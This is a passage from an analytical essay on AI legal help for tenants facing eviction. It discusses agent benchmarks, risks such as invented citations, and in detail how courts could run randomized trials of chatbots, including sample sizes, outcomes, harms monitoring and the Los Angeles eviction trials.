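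The extra documents could matter. In Quincy, a motion ghostwritten by a lawyer got one control tenant's case dismissed, and an AI agent could look for grounds for such a motion in every case. Sandefur's pooled studies also suggest that lawyers' advantage comes more from handling basic procedure than from handling difficult law, and procedure is easier to automate. Lynn White, the Long Beach tenant who won her appeal, compared AI to "an on-demand research assistant" (HSJ Chronicle, *Self-Represented Litigants Turn to AI as Legal Shortcut*).

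Agents are already good at written legal work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 tasks, many from corporate practice, that agents did from a folder of documents. The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96 percent of the individual requirements and took about half an hour and $10.55 per task. Another, Muse Ember, did almost as well for 12 cents a task. Tenants in the Massachusetts Housing Court who were offered a full lawyer received 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, which no legal aid office can give everyone.

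The same test also gives a reason for caution, because Gemini 4 Argon met every requirement in only 27 percent of tasks. An eviction answer has fewer requirements than a merger, but even an agent that got each of ten requirements right 96 percent of the time would produce a flawless document only about two times in three. Busy lawyers make mistakes too, however, and many of the agent's errors wouldn't affect the case. Agents are also improving quickly. On an earlier version of this test, the top score rose from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October, according to Zhang, Esposito and Yang.

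An AI agent might also pose some of the threat that the Quincy lawyers did. Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Borrower Litigation*, a law firm's alert to its lender clients, warns that borrowers who use AI now file answers and counterclaims that may raise lenders' costs and delay enforcement. The firm has an interest in making the risk sound serious. But if landlords and lenders come to expect a competent reply to every filing, some will offer better terms to avoid one. Landlords who use AI may also give tenants more defences. *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, from the landlords' association MassLandlords, warns that notices written by chatbots can contain errors that delay or end a case.

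Defenders of AI help add that most users would otherwise have no help at all. An expert in Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* argues that policymakers should take this into account even if the tool is imperfect. This is a good reason to compare AI users with people who have no help, as the Memphis trial nearly did for lawyers. But it isn't enough to justify releasing any particular tool, since a bad answer can cause a tenant to lose a case they might have settled.

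### What the agent can't do, and what the other side can

An AI agent can't appear in court, and many cases end in a hallway negotiation or before a judge. If the Quincy control group's jury demands failed because landlords doubted that the tenants could try the case, motions drafted by AI could fail for the same reason. A tenant could consult the agent by phone during the negotiation, but nobody seems to have tested whether that changes the terms.

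An agent also depends on the user for facts, whereas the Vals AI tasks supply the documents in advance. Better models may not solve this. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 finding that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Users under stress are also poor at catching errors. One of the Stanford student teams built a tool to help tenants reopen default judgments, and found that these tenants tended to trust polished output and could not be expected to recognise an invented citation. The team redesigned the tool for trained staff to use with the tenant, which makes it safer but leaves it limited by the staff shortage that AI was supposed to solve.

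Landlords and creditors can also use AI, and they can adopt it more easily because a company can automate all its lawsuits at once, while each defendant has to find and use a tool separately. The Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told The New York Times that debt buyers can now profit from suing over smaller balances because technology has made it easy to analyse large batches of overdue accounts (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026). In the four states with data, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 and accounted for 23 percent of all debt suits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

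It isn't clear how much of this increase is due to AI, because household debt also reached a record. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) notes that other civil cases did not rise in the same way despite similar economic conditions, but one would expect rising debt to increase debt suits in particular. More lawsuits could cancel out the benefit of more answers. If creditors file 1,000 suits and 90 percent end in default, there are 900 default judgments. If AI help cuts the default rate to 80 percent but creditors file 2,000 suits, there are 1,600.

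Courts may also slow down under the extra volume. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented federal cases generated 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. But those cases were not taking longer to finish, so the slowdown is still a prediction, at least in federal courts. Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as the burden, and notes that filings by represented parties rose nearly 8 percent between 2020 and 2025.

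A slower court would help some people and hurt others. Tenants facing eviction stay in their homes while they wait, and delay costs the landlord money, which may improve the terms of a settlement. But delay would hurt people waiting for a divorce and tenants suing to get a deposit back. Landlords could also pass on the cost of longer cases, as they seem to have done in New York.

### How far the old trials apply to a new helper

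The trials of human help best predict AI help where the obstacle has nothing to do with the helper. A filing fee, a closed rent programme or a law with few defences would limit an AI agent as much as a lawyer. So the Memphis result is a good reason to doubt that any legal helper, human or AI, can prevent many judgments for long when the tenant owes the rent and nobody will pay it.

The trials are much less useful for judging how well an agent would do a lawyer's work. No trial randomly assigned people a helper who was always available but could never enter the courtroom. The low estimate in the worked example also rests on the San Mateo comparison, which did not use random assignment. If an agent that stays for the whole case does better than a lawyer who leaves after the answer, the estimate of 17 homes is too low.

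The people in the trials also differed from those a public chatbot would serve. Memphis tenants had filled in an online application, and Quincy tenants had replied to a letter. People who ignore the court's papers may use a chatbot less often and less effectively. But the trials also left out people who would never call a lawyer but might type a question into a phone. Nobody knows whether a chatbot would relieve stress as much as Memphis tenants expected a lawyer to, or whether that relief would help people open the next letter from the court.

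## How to test AI legal help in real courts

The closest thing to a field trial of AI legal help took place in 2026 among homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, who could appeal to lower their property tax. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households and gave them all a website with information about their property, filing instructions and supporting evidence. For a randomly chosen half, the website also had a chatbot, and 78 percent of these households started a conversation with it. In the chatbot group, 50.5 percent filed an appeal without hiring an agent, compared with 41.4 percent of the other households.

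In a trial of this size, a measured gain of 9.1 points means the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The gain is also in filing, which doesn't always lead to better results. *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz 2026), the trial's registration, includes a plan to check whether the appeals succeeded too. Even so, the trial shows that researchers can run a randomized trial of a chatbot with people who face a real deadline and use official records to find out what they did.

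A county court could do the same to test, for example, a chatbot that explains an eviction summons, drafts the tenant's answer and tracks deadlines.

### Whom to randomize

As landlords file their cases, the court could randomly select half of the summonses and print a link to the chatbot on them. The comparison would then cover every tenant, including those who never open the envelope. The Dallas trial covered a much more willing group, since the researchers mailed 45,200 postcards to recruit 645 households. Randomizing people after they reach a website takes a smaller trial and is a good way to improve the tool. But a court has to randomize the summonses to decide whether to print the link on all of them.

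Researchers may have to leave some people out. Holz planned to drop households that had appealed before the postcard arrived, because the website could not have affected that decision. Such exclusions don't bias the comparison if the same rule applies to both groups and depends only on events before the help was offered. Dropping tenants who never opened the chatbot could bias it. The evaluation of the California lottery made this mistake when it dropped tenants who had won a free lawyer but not used one.

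A trial should put tenants on the same lease in the same group, because one will tell the other what they received. For this reason, Bi (2026), in *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, randomized text messages in Philadelphia by eviction filing, with about 1,500 filings in each of three groups. Bi also randomized separately in the ZIP codes where tenants had a right to counsel, since tenants there already received outreach about free lawyers.

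Randomizing weeks rather than visitors makes more sense when staff use the tool. A clerk at a self-help centre who uses an AI assistant for one visitor can't easily ignore what they learned from it when helping the next. The court could turn the tool on only in randomly chosen weeks. It would have to count each visitor under the week they first came, and some of what staff learned while the tool was on would still carry over to the weeks when it was off.

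Randomizing whole courts is the right design when the tool might change how judges or landlords treat everyone, but it requires a larger sample than randomizing individuals. Cases in the same courthouse share judges and local habits, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand cases spread across the state. To adjust for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per court and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between courts. With 500 cases per court and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many people.

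### What the control group gets

The control group should get whatever help the court gives people now, but in late 2026 some of those people already use AI on their own. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil suits filed this year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. Those documents come from people who sue, and tenants may use AI less. A survey cited in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* found that 40 percent of Texas homeowners who appealed without an agent had used a general tool such as ChatGPT.

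Researchers can't stop the control group from using a public chatbot and shouldn't try, but they can ask both groups what help they used. The trial then measures what the court's tool adds to the help people already find, as the Southwark housing trial will. If the groups do equally well, the court has learned that its tool is no better than what tenants already had, which is a good reason not to pay for it, but not whether chatbots help tenants. To test that, researchers could mail a random half of tenants a short guide to using a public chatbot, with a list of the facts and papers to give it. Suppose the guide raised chatbot use by 20 percentage points and the share of tenants who answered their cases by 4 points. The estimated effect of chatbot use on answering would then be 20 points, provided the guide affected answering only by increasing chatbot use.

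Adding a third group to the trial would show whether conversation with a chatbot matters. The first group would get the usual papers, the second a link to a plain guide and a fillable form, and the third the same page with a chatbot. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether a gain came from the AI or from the form, and the Boston mailings suggest that a ready-made form helps a lot.

### When a lottery is fair

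When a legal aid office has more eligible clients than it can serve, some will go without help however it chooses. This is the usual reply to legal aid lawyers, who often dislike leaving a client's help to chance. Greiner and Pattanayak looked for offices in this position, where a lottery changes only how the office chooses. Offices could still screen out cases they didn't want, as long as they did it before the draw.

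Greiner used the same argument for a lawyer-for-the-day table in Albuquerque, where hearings last about five minutes and landlords win almost all of them. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* (Greiner and Griffin, 2020) describes a pilot that would randomly assign about 50 tenants to full representation, brief advice or a leaflet. The pilot was meant mainly to find out how many tenants would enrol and keep answering surveys. A full trial with this design would directly compare partial help with full representation. The registration lists the pilot as completed in 2021 but has no posted results.

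Scarcity is a weaker argument for a lottery when the help comes from a chatbot, because software can serve everyone at once. Lawyers who check its answers still have limited time, so a court that requires such checks may be able to serve only some tenants. Otherwise, the reason for a lottery has to be that nobody knows whether the tool helps.

That is a serious argument, because help that looks harmless has done harm. In Arizona, self-help materials linked tenants to a website where they could look up their case, find defences and fill in an answer. Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies* reports that evicted tenants tried out the prototypes, a larger group tested three of them online, and legal aid lawyers helped work out the website's logic. But *Eviction by Design* (Bernal 2019) reported that in a randomized trial the materials did not improve attendance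 or case outcomes, and the tenants who got them were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money. In Greiner and Pattanayak's unemployment trial, the offer of help came with an average delay of about two weeks, and roughly a third of the claimants had been wrongly refused benefits and were waiting for money they were owed.

The control group should never get less than the court already provides. A tenant whom the sheriff will lock out in three days should go straight to a lawyer, outside the lottery. In Memphis, Caspi and Rafkin had to write to the tenants who lost the draw, and judged it more ethical to include some information about their rights than to send only a refusal. This gave the control group a little help, which is a minor drawback for the study.

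The court can change the wording of its own summons without asking each tenant, subject to an ethics board's review. Researchers need consent to survey people or study their chats, and they should ask for it before randomly assigning people to groups. If they ask afterwards, people assigned to get help will agree more often, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

### From the answer to the new address

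Researchers should name one main outcome before the trial starts. If they test five outcomes at the usual 5 percent level and the tool has no effect, the chance that at least one looks like a real effect can be as high as 23 percent. An early outcome such as the answer rate gives quick results, but measuring only that rate would have made the San Mateo clinics look successful even though few of their clients kept their homes.

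| Outcome | Where to find it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer filed on time | Court file | Whether the answer raised the right defence |
| Default judgment | Court file | Tenants who moved out before the landlord asked for one |
| Any judgment for the landlord | Court file | Tenants with a judgment who paid and stayed |
| Possession | Sheriff's records, settlement terms, survey | Tenants who left without an order |
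| Money owed | Judgment, settlement terms, survey | Private deals, and whether anyone paid |
| Where the tenant lives six months later | Survey, address records | People nobody can find |
| Harms | Chat logs, court file, expert review | Errors that neither side noticed |

Possession is hard to measure because a judgment for possession doesn't always mean the tenant has to leave. In Philadelphia, the court may record one when a tenant signs an agreement to pay and stay, even though the tenant can remain as long as they keep to it. Bi therefore counts these tenants as evicted only if they break the agreement. Bi mainly measures time in the home as the number of days from the filing to the date the landlord legally gets the home back. For tenants who never reach such a date, Bi calculates a high figure, which assumes they could stay until the lease ended, and a low one, which assumes that everyone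 with an agreement left at its first deadline. The true figure is somewhere between the two, but it can't be determined from the court file.

Trials should measure harms as carefully as benefits. A missed deadline shows up in the court file as a late answer or a default. Researchers can find invented cases by checking every citation in the filings of both groups, since control tenants may be using chatbots too. False statements are harder to catch, because someone has to compare the filing with what the tenant told the tool. Researchers should measure delay separately from whether people win or lose, because it helps some people and hurts others.

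Surveys can be badly misleading about where people went. In Memphis, only 39 percent of the tenants contacted replied, and the response rate differed between lottery winners and losers, and between tenants with and without judgments.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and 550 of the 1,000 tenants in each group have moved after six months. In the control group, 30 percent of those who moved and 50 percent of those who stayed reply to the survey, so 165 of the 390 replies, or 42 percent, come from tenants who moved. In the chatbot group, tenants who moved are easier to reach because they gave the tool a current phone number, so 40 percent of them reply. Those who stayed still reply at 50 percent, so 220 of the 445 replies, or 49 percent, come from tenants who moved. The survey would wrongly suggest that the chatbot caused more tenants to move.

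Researchers need both court records, which cover everyone, and surveys, which miss many people but catch informal moves that the records miss. They can check the survey against the court file by comparing judgment rates for those who replied with rates for the whole group. The Memphis researchers did this and found almost the same effect on judgments in the survey as in the records. That is reassuring about the survey's results on judgments, but less so about its results on moves. To get more replies, researchers can collect several ways to reach each person before random assignment, pay more for replies, and phone a random sample of the people who didn't answer.

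### How many tenants the trial needs

A small trial can miss a useful effect, as the Housing Court trial in Massachusetts may have done. The size needed in each group depends on the rate without help (p₁), the rate with help (p₂) and how sure the researchers want to be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which researchers call 80 percent power.

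Landlords won judgments against 61 percent of the control group in Memphis. Suppose a chatbot cut that to 53 percent. That is an ambitious target, because an 8-point drop would match the estimated effect of the Memphis lawyers after the rent money ran out. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need about 600 tenants in each group to detect it (7.84 × (0.238 + 0.249) ÷ 0.0064).

That assumes everyone offered the chatbot uses it. If only 30 percent do, and the rest get no benefit, the difference between the groups shrinks to 30 percent of 8, or 2.4 points. The formula divides by the square of this difference, so the trial has to be about eleven times as large.

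| Situation | Gap in judgments | Tenants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the tool uses it | 8 points | 600 |
| 78 percent use it, as in Dallas | 6.2 points | 1,000 |
| 30 percent use it | 2.4 points | 6,500 |
| 30 percent use it, and 10 percent of the control group use an equally good public chatbot | 1.6 points | 15,000 |
| Everyone uses it, but the lottery is among courts with 500 cases each | 8 points | 3,600 |

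Los Angeles County, with 47,000 eviction cases a year, could fill a trial of 13,000 in about 14 weeks. A county with 2,000 cases a year would take more than six years, and the chatbot would have changed greatly by then. Smaller courts would have to run a joint trial.

Finding out who benefits most is also much harder. The Dallas gain was smaller among less educated homeowners, those with cheaper homes, and racial or ethnic minorities, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure of these differences. To tell whether the effect is 8 points larger in one half of the sample than in the other, a trial needs four times as many people as it needs to find an 8-point effect overall. Since AI help could widen the gap between litigants, it is worth funding at least one trial large enough to measure these differences.

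If 39 percent of tenants reply to a survey, a trial needs about 1,540 tenants in each group to get 600 replies from each, and enrolling more tenants doesn't reduce nonresponse bias.

### A helper that changes during the trial

Unlike a leaflet, an AI tool may change before the last case in a trial ends. If tenants join the trial over six months and researchers follow each case for another six, the results will describe a model that is at least a year old. Stanford researchers tested the Los Angeles tool for checking default judgments with law students. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, which was already an old model when *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* appeared in July 2026.

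Researchers could freeze the model for the whole trial, which makes the result clear but soon out of date, and may be impossible if the company retires the model. Or they could let the model improve and measure the service as tenants actually get it. In that case they would need to keep assigning tenants by lottery throughout the trial, so that each version has its own control group from the same weeks. Comparing tenants who used the old model in spring with tenants who used the new one in autumn would be a mistake, because the cases and the courts may have changed too.

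The tool should record which version answered each question, what the tenant typed and what the tool drafted. Researchers can then compare the draft with the document the court received, and see whether tenants gave up, edited the draft or filed it unread. Holz and colleagues used such records to work out why their chatbot led more people to file. The chatbot seemed to help people judge the evidence they already had, for instance which nearby homes made the best comparison.

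These logs also put the people in them at risk. A tenant may mention an unregistered lodger, their immigration status or a violent partner, and a landlord's lawyer might try to obtain the record. Tenants should know before they type who can read the record and when the court will delete it. Researchers can store names separately from the text and collect only what they need. Some tasks don't need a language model, and two of the five student teams whose work Hagan and Al Haider describe built the core of their tools from fixed rules. Using fixed rules has the benefit of sending less sensitive information to outside companies.

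Before any real tenant uses the tool, experts should test it on questions whose answers they already agree on. The Stanford course judged its prototypes on accuracy, whether the intended users could finish the task, whether a person controlled every decision that could do harm, whether staff could adopt the tool, and whether someone could keep it up to date. Only the first three need to be settled before a small pilot. Teams also tried to provoke the worst failures. One rule-based detector of faulty eviction notices got stuck at about 20 percent accuracy, which is low enough to reject it without testing it in court.

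During the trial, lawyers should read a random sample of conversations without knowing how the cases ended. They also need the case file, or they will miss defences the chatbot never asked about. Reviewers won't always agree. In the Los Angeles audit, trained law students used a detailed checklist, but two of them still disagreed in 8 percent of files on whether the amount of the debt met the legal requirements. The researchers had three people judge each file and took the majority view.

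If reviewers read 300 conversations and find no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent (a rough rule is to divide 3 by the number read). In a trial with 1,950 users, that rate would mean about 20 people with, for example, the wrong deadline. Having a lawyer check every answer before the tenant sees it would be safer, but then the trial would test a lawyer with an AI assistant, and the court must be prepared to keep paying for the lawyer.

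The trial also needs rules for stopping, written in advance and applied by people who did not build the tool. A single wrong deadline should be enough to pause the tool, warn everyone who got the same advice and fix the error. Stopping because one group is doing worse should take stronger evidence, because if researchers check the results five times and stop whenever the difference passes the usual 5 percent test, they will wrongly stop the trial of a tool with no effect about 14 percent of the time. Researchers should also not stop early because more people are filing answers, since the judgments and debts come later.

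Landlords may adapt too. *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025), which appears to describe the same Arizona trial, reports that Hispanic tenants who got the materials were more likely to face an order removing them from their homes, and that corporate landlords were less likely to drop cases against tenants who got them. The researchers suggest that some tenants resisted enough to provoke the landlord but not enough to win. This explanation is a guess, and differences that appear only in some groups are more likely to be due to chance. It is still a good reason to record what landlords do after a tenant uses the tool, including the motions they file and the terms they offer.

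Landlords' long-run response is harder to test. Landlords have little reason to change anything if only one tenant in ten has the chatbot, but they may write better notices or settle sooner if every tenant has it. Researchers could offer the chatbot to 80 percent of tenants in some randomly chosen courts, 20 percent in others and none in the rest. They could compare tenants without the chatbot in the 80 percent courts with tenants in the courts where nobody was offered it, and any difference would be due to changes in how landlords or judges behaved.

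### The trials in Los Angeles

Most of this is being tried in the Los Angeles court. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a trial of 20,000 eviction cases, planned to run from April to September 2026. Bernal also ran the Arizona trial, and Caspi ran the one in Memphis.

The trial tests four things, none of them AI: a redesigned version of the notice that the court sends to every tenant, a link to free online copies of the case documents, a link to a tool for filing an answer online, and text-message reminders. There are five versions of the notice, each with or without the texts, which makes ten groups of 2,000 cases each. Every case counts towards both the comparison of notices and the comparison of texts, so the design needs far fewer cases than separate trials would. But it works best if the texts help about as much with one notice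 as with another.

The last digit of the case number determines a case's group. The clerk hands out numbers in order, so this should be nearly as good as a lottery, and a lawyer who files ten cases in a row will have one in each group. But anyone who knows the rule can tell a case's group from its number. The researchers plan to check that the groups are similar in landlords, neighbourhoods and number of tenants.

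About 40 percent of tenants who get the current notice file an answer. The trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in that share of 3.1 percentage points from the redesigned notice, or 1.9 points from the texts. The other main outcomes include default judgments, dismissals, whether the tenant gets a lawyer, and whether the court issues the order that lets the sheriff remove the tenant.

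The trial may well show that more tenants file answers without being able to show that more keep their homes. If a fifth of tenants keep their homes, the trial, with 4,000 cases in each group, could reliably detect a change of about 2.5 percentage points in that share. If the new notice raised the share of tenants who answer by 10 points, and 18 percent of those additional tenants kept their homes, as in San Mateo, the change would be at most 1.8 points. The researchers hope to learn more by linking cases to the amounts awarded, settlement terms, credit records and phone location data, which would show when people moved without relying on surveys. It is not yet certain that they can link the records, and many tenants might object to the use of their phone's location.

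The text reminders rely on mobile numbers supplied by landlords. Since 2 January 2026, anyone filing one of these eviction cases has had to give the court every mobile number they have for the tenant, according to Green Filing, an electronic filing company. Some tenants in the group meant to get texts won't receive them because their landlord has no number or an old one, which will shrink the measured effect.

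The trial's results do not appear to be out yet. Stanford University described it as under way in August 2026, and its registration gives an end date of December 2027. Bi's Philadelphia trial, which was due to finish in March 2026, has no posted results either. Another registered trial, *The Impact of Renter Education on Risk of Eviction* (2023), tests teaching renters rather than changing what the court sends them.

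The Stanford team plans to evaluate three AI tools in the Los Angeles court, and each raises a different design problem.

The tool for checking default judgments has the easiest task, because it doesn't require the defendant to do anything. In the test on law students, those who had it were 5.3 points more accurate on the average legal requirement and 26 percent faster. But only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case with a defect serious enough to block the judgment. Students with the tool rejected 9 of these and students without it rejected 8, so the trial provides little evidence about the errors that matter most. Court staff may gain more, since they have about four minutes per case while the students had up to ten. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six that the court should have refused for serious defects, but it had refused none.

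A real trial could randomly assign requests, as they arrive, to staff review with or without the tool. If staff refused 0.5 percent of requests without the tool and 3 percent with it, about 430 requests in each group would be enough to show the difference. Los Angeles handles as many as 30,000 debt requests a year, and at that rate it would receive enough for both groups in less than two weeks. Experts who did not know which group a case was in would have to check whether the refusals were correct. Staff might also learn from the tool to spot the same faults without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

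A lottery among individuals could overstate the benefit of the referral tool, which would send litigants to suitable legal help. If the legal aid offices are already full, each tenant who gets help through the tool may take the place of a tenant in the control group. The tool would then seem to raise the share of tenants with a lawyer, even though the total stayed the same. Researchers would have to count everyone the offices helped, or randomize by courthouse.

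The online settlement platform, a project with the American Arbitration Association and the company ODR.com, needs both sides to take part, so the case is the natural unit for the trial. The Rhode Center notes that earlier platforms often reproduced the court's existing obstacles in digital form. Many tenants already settle on bad terms, so a rise in settlements would not show that this platform was better. The trial should compare what people agreed to pay, how long they had to move and whether they kept to the agreement.

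### When a lottery is the wrong tool

Researchers can't use a lottery to test a change that reaches everyone at once, such as a new law or a lower statewide filing fee. A lottery among tenants in one city also can't show whether landlords will raise rents in response to legal help. For these questions, researchers need natural experiments that compare whole places, as in the New York studies of rents.

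Another way to test AI legal help is to compare cases from before and after a change that happened on a known day. When a court redesigned the notices it sent with citations, ideas42's *How behaviorally designed notices increase timely responses* compared citations from about five weeks before the change with those from nine weeks after it. This method is cheap and often the only choice when a court has already switched. It works if nothing else changed at around the same time.

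Los Angeles in 2026 shows how risky that assumption is. The rule about mobile numbers began on 2 January. On 16 March, the court's main downtown courthouse began a pilot with more settlement conferences before trial and free legal help for poor tenants, according to the Mayor's Fund for Los Angeles' *Thousands of Angelenos Facing Eviction Now Have a Free Lifeline Before Trial*. The randomized trial of new notices was due to start two weeks later. Someone who compared cases from February and May would credit the notices with the effects of the settlement pilot. The randomized trial avoids this bias because the pilot reaches all ten groups alike. But the notices might do more or less good in a court without the pilot.

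Researchers could also use the boundaries between the areas that courthouses serve. *Eviction Reduction via Court Policy?* describes how the side of the street a tenant lives on can decide which Los Angeles courthouse hears their case. If one courthouse adopted an AI tool and its neighbour didn't, researchers could compare tenants who live a few streets apart, before and after the tool was introduced. They would still have to allow for differences in judges and travel distance.

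A staged rollout is the best choice when a court system has already decided to give everyone the tool but can't install it everywhere at once. The system should set the order by lottery. New York chose which ZIP codes went first, so researchers had to argue that the others were a fair comparison. A rollout also needs enough places, and the four ZIP codes in Tulsa were too few. Caspi and Rafkin add that landlords and tenants in places still waiting may react to the rollout nearby, which can bias the comparison even if the order is random.

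Improvements in AI also complicate a staggered rollout. The courts that start last will probably get a better model than the courts that started first, and their tenants will have had better public chatbots while they waited. A three-year rollout would therefore mix the effect of having the tool with the effect of AI improving. The rollout should take months, and every court using the tool should have the same version at the same time.
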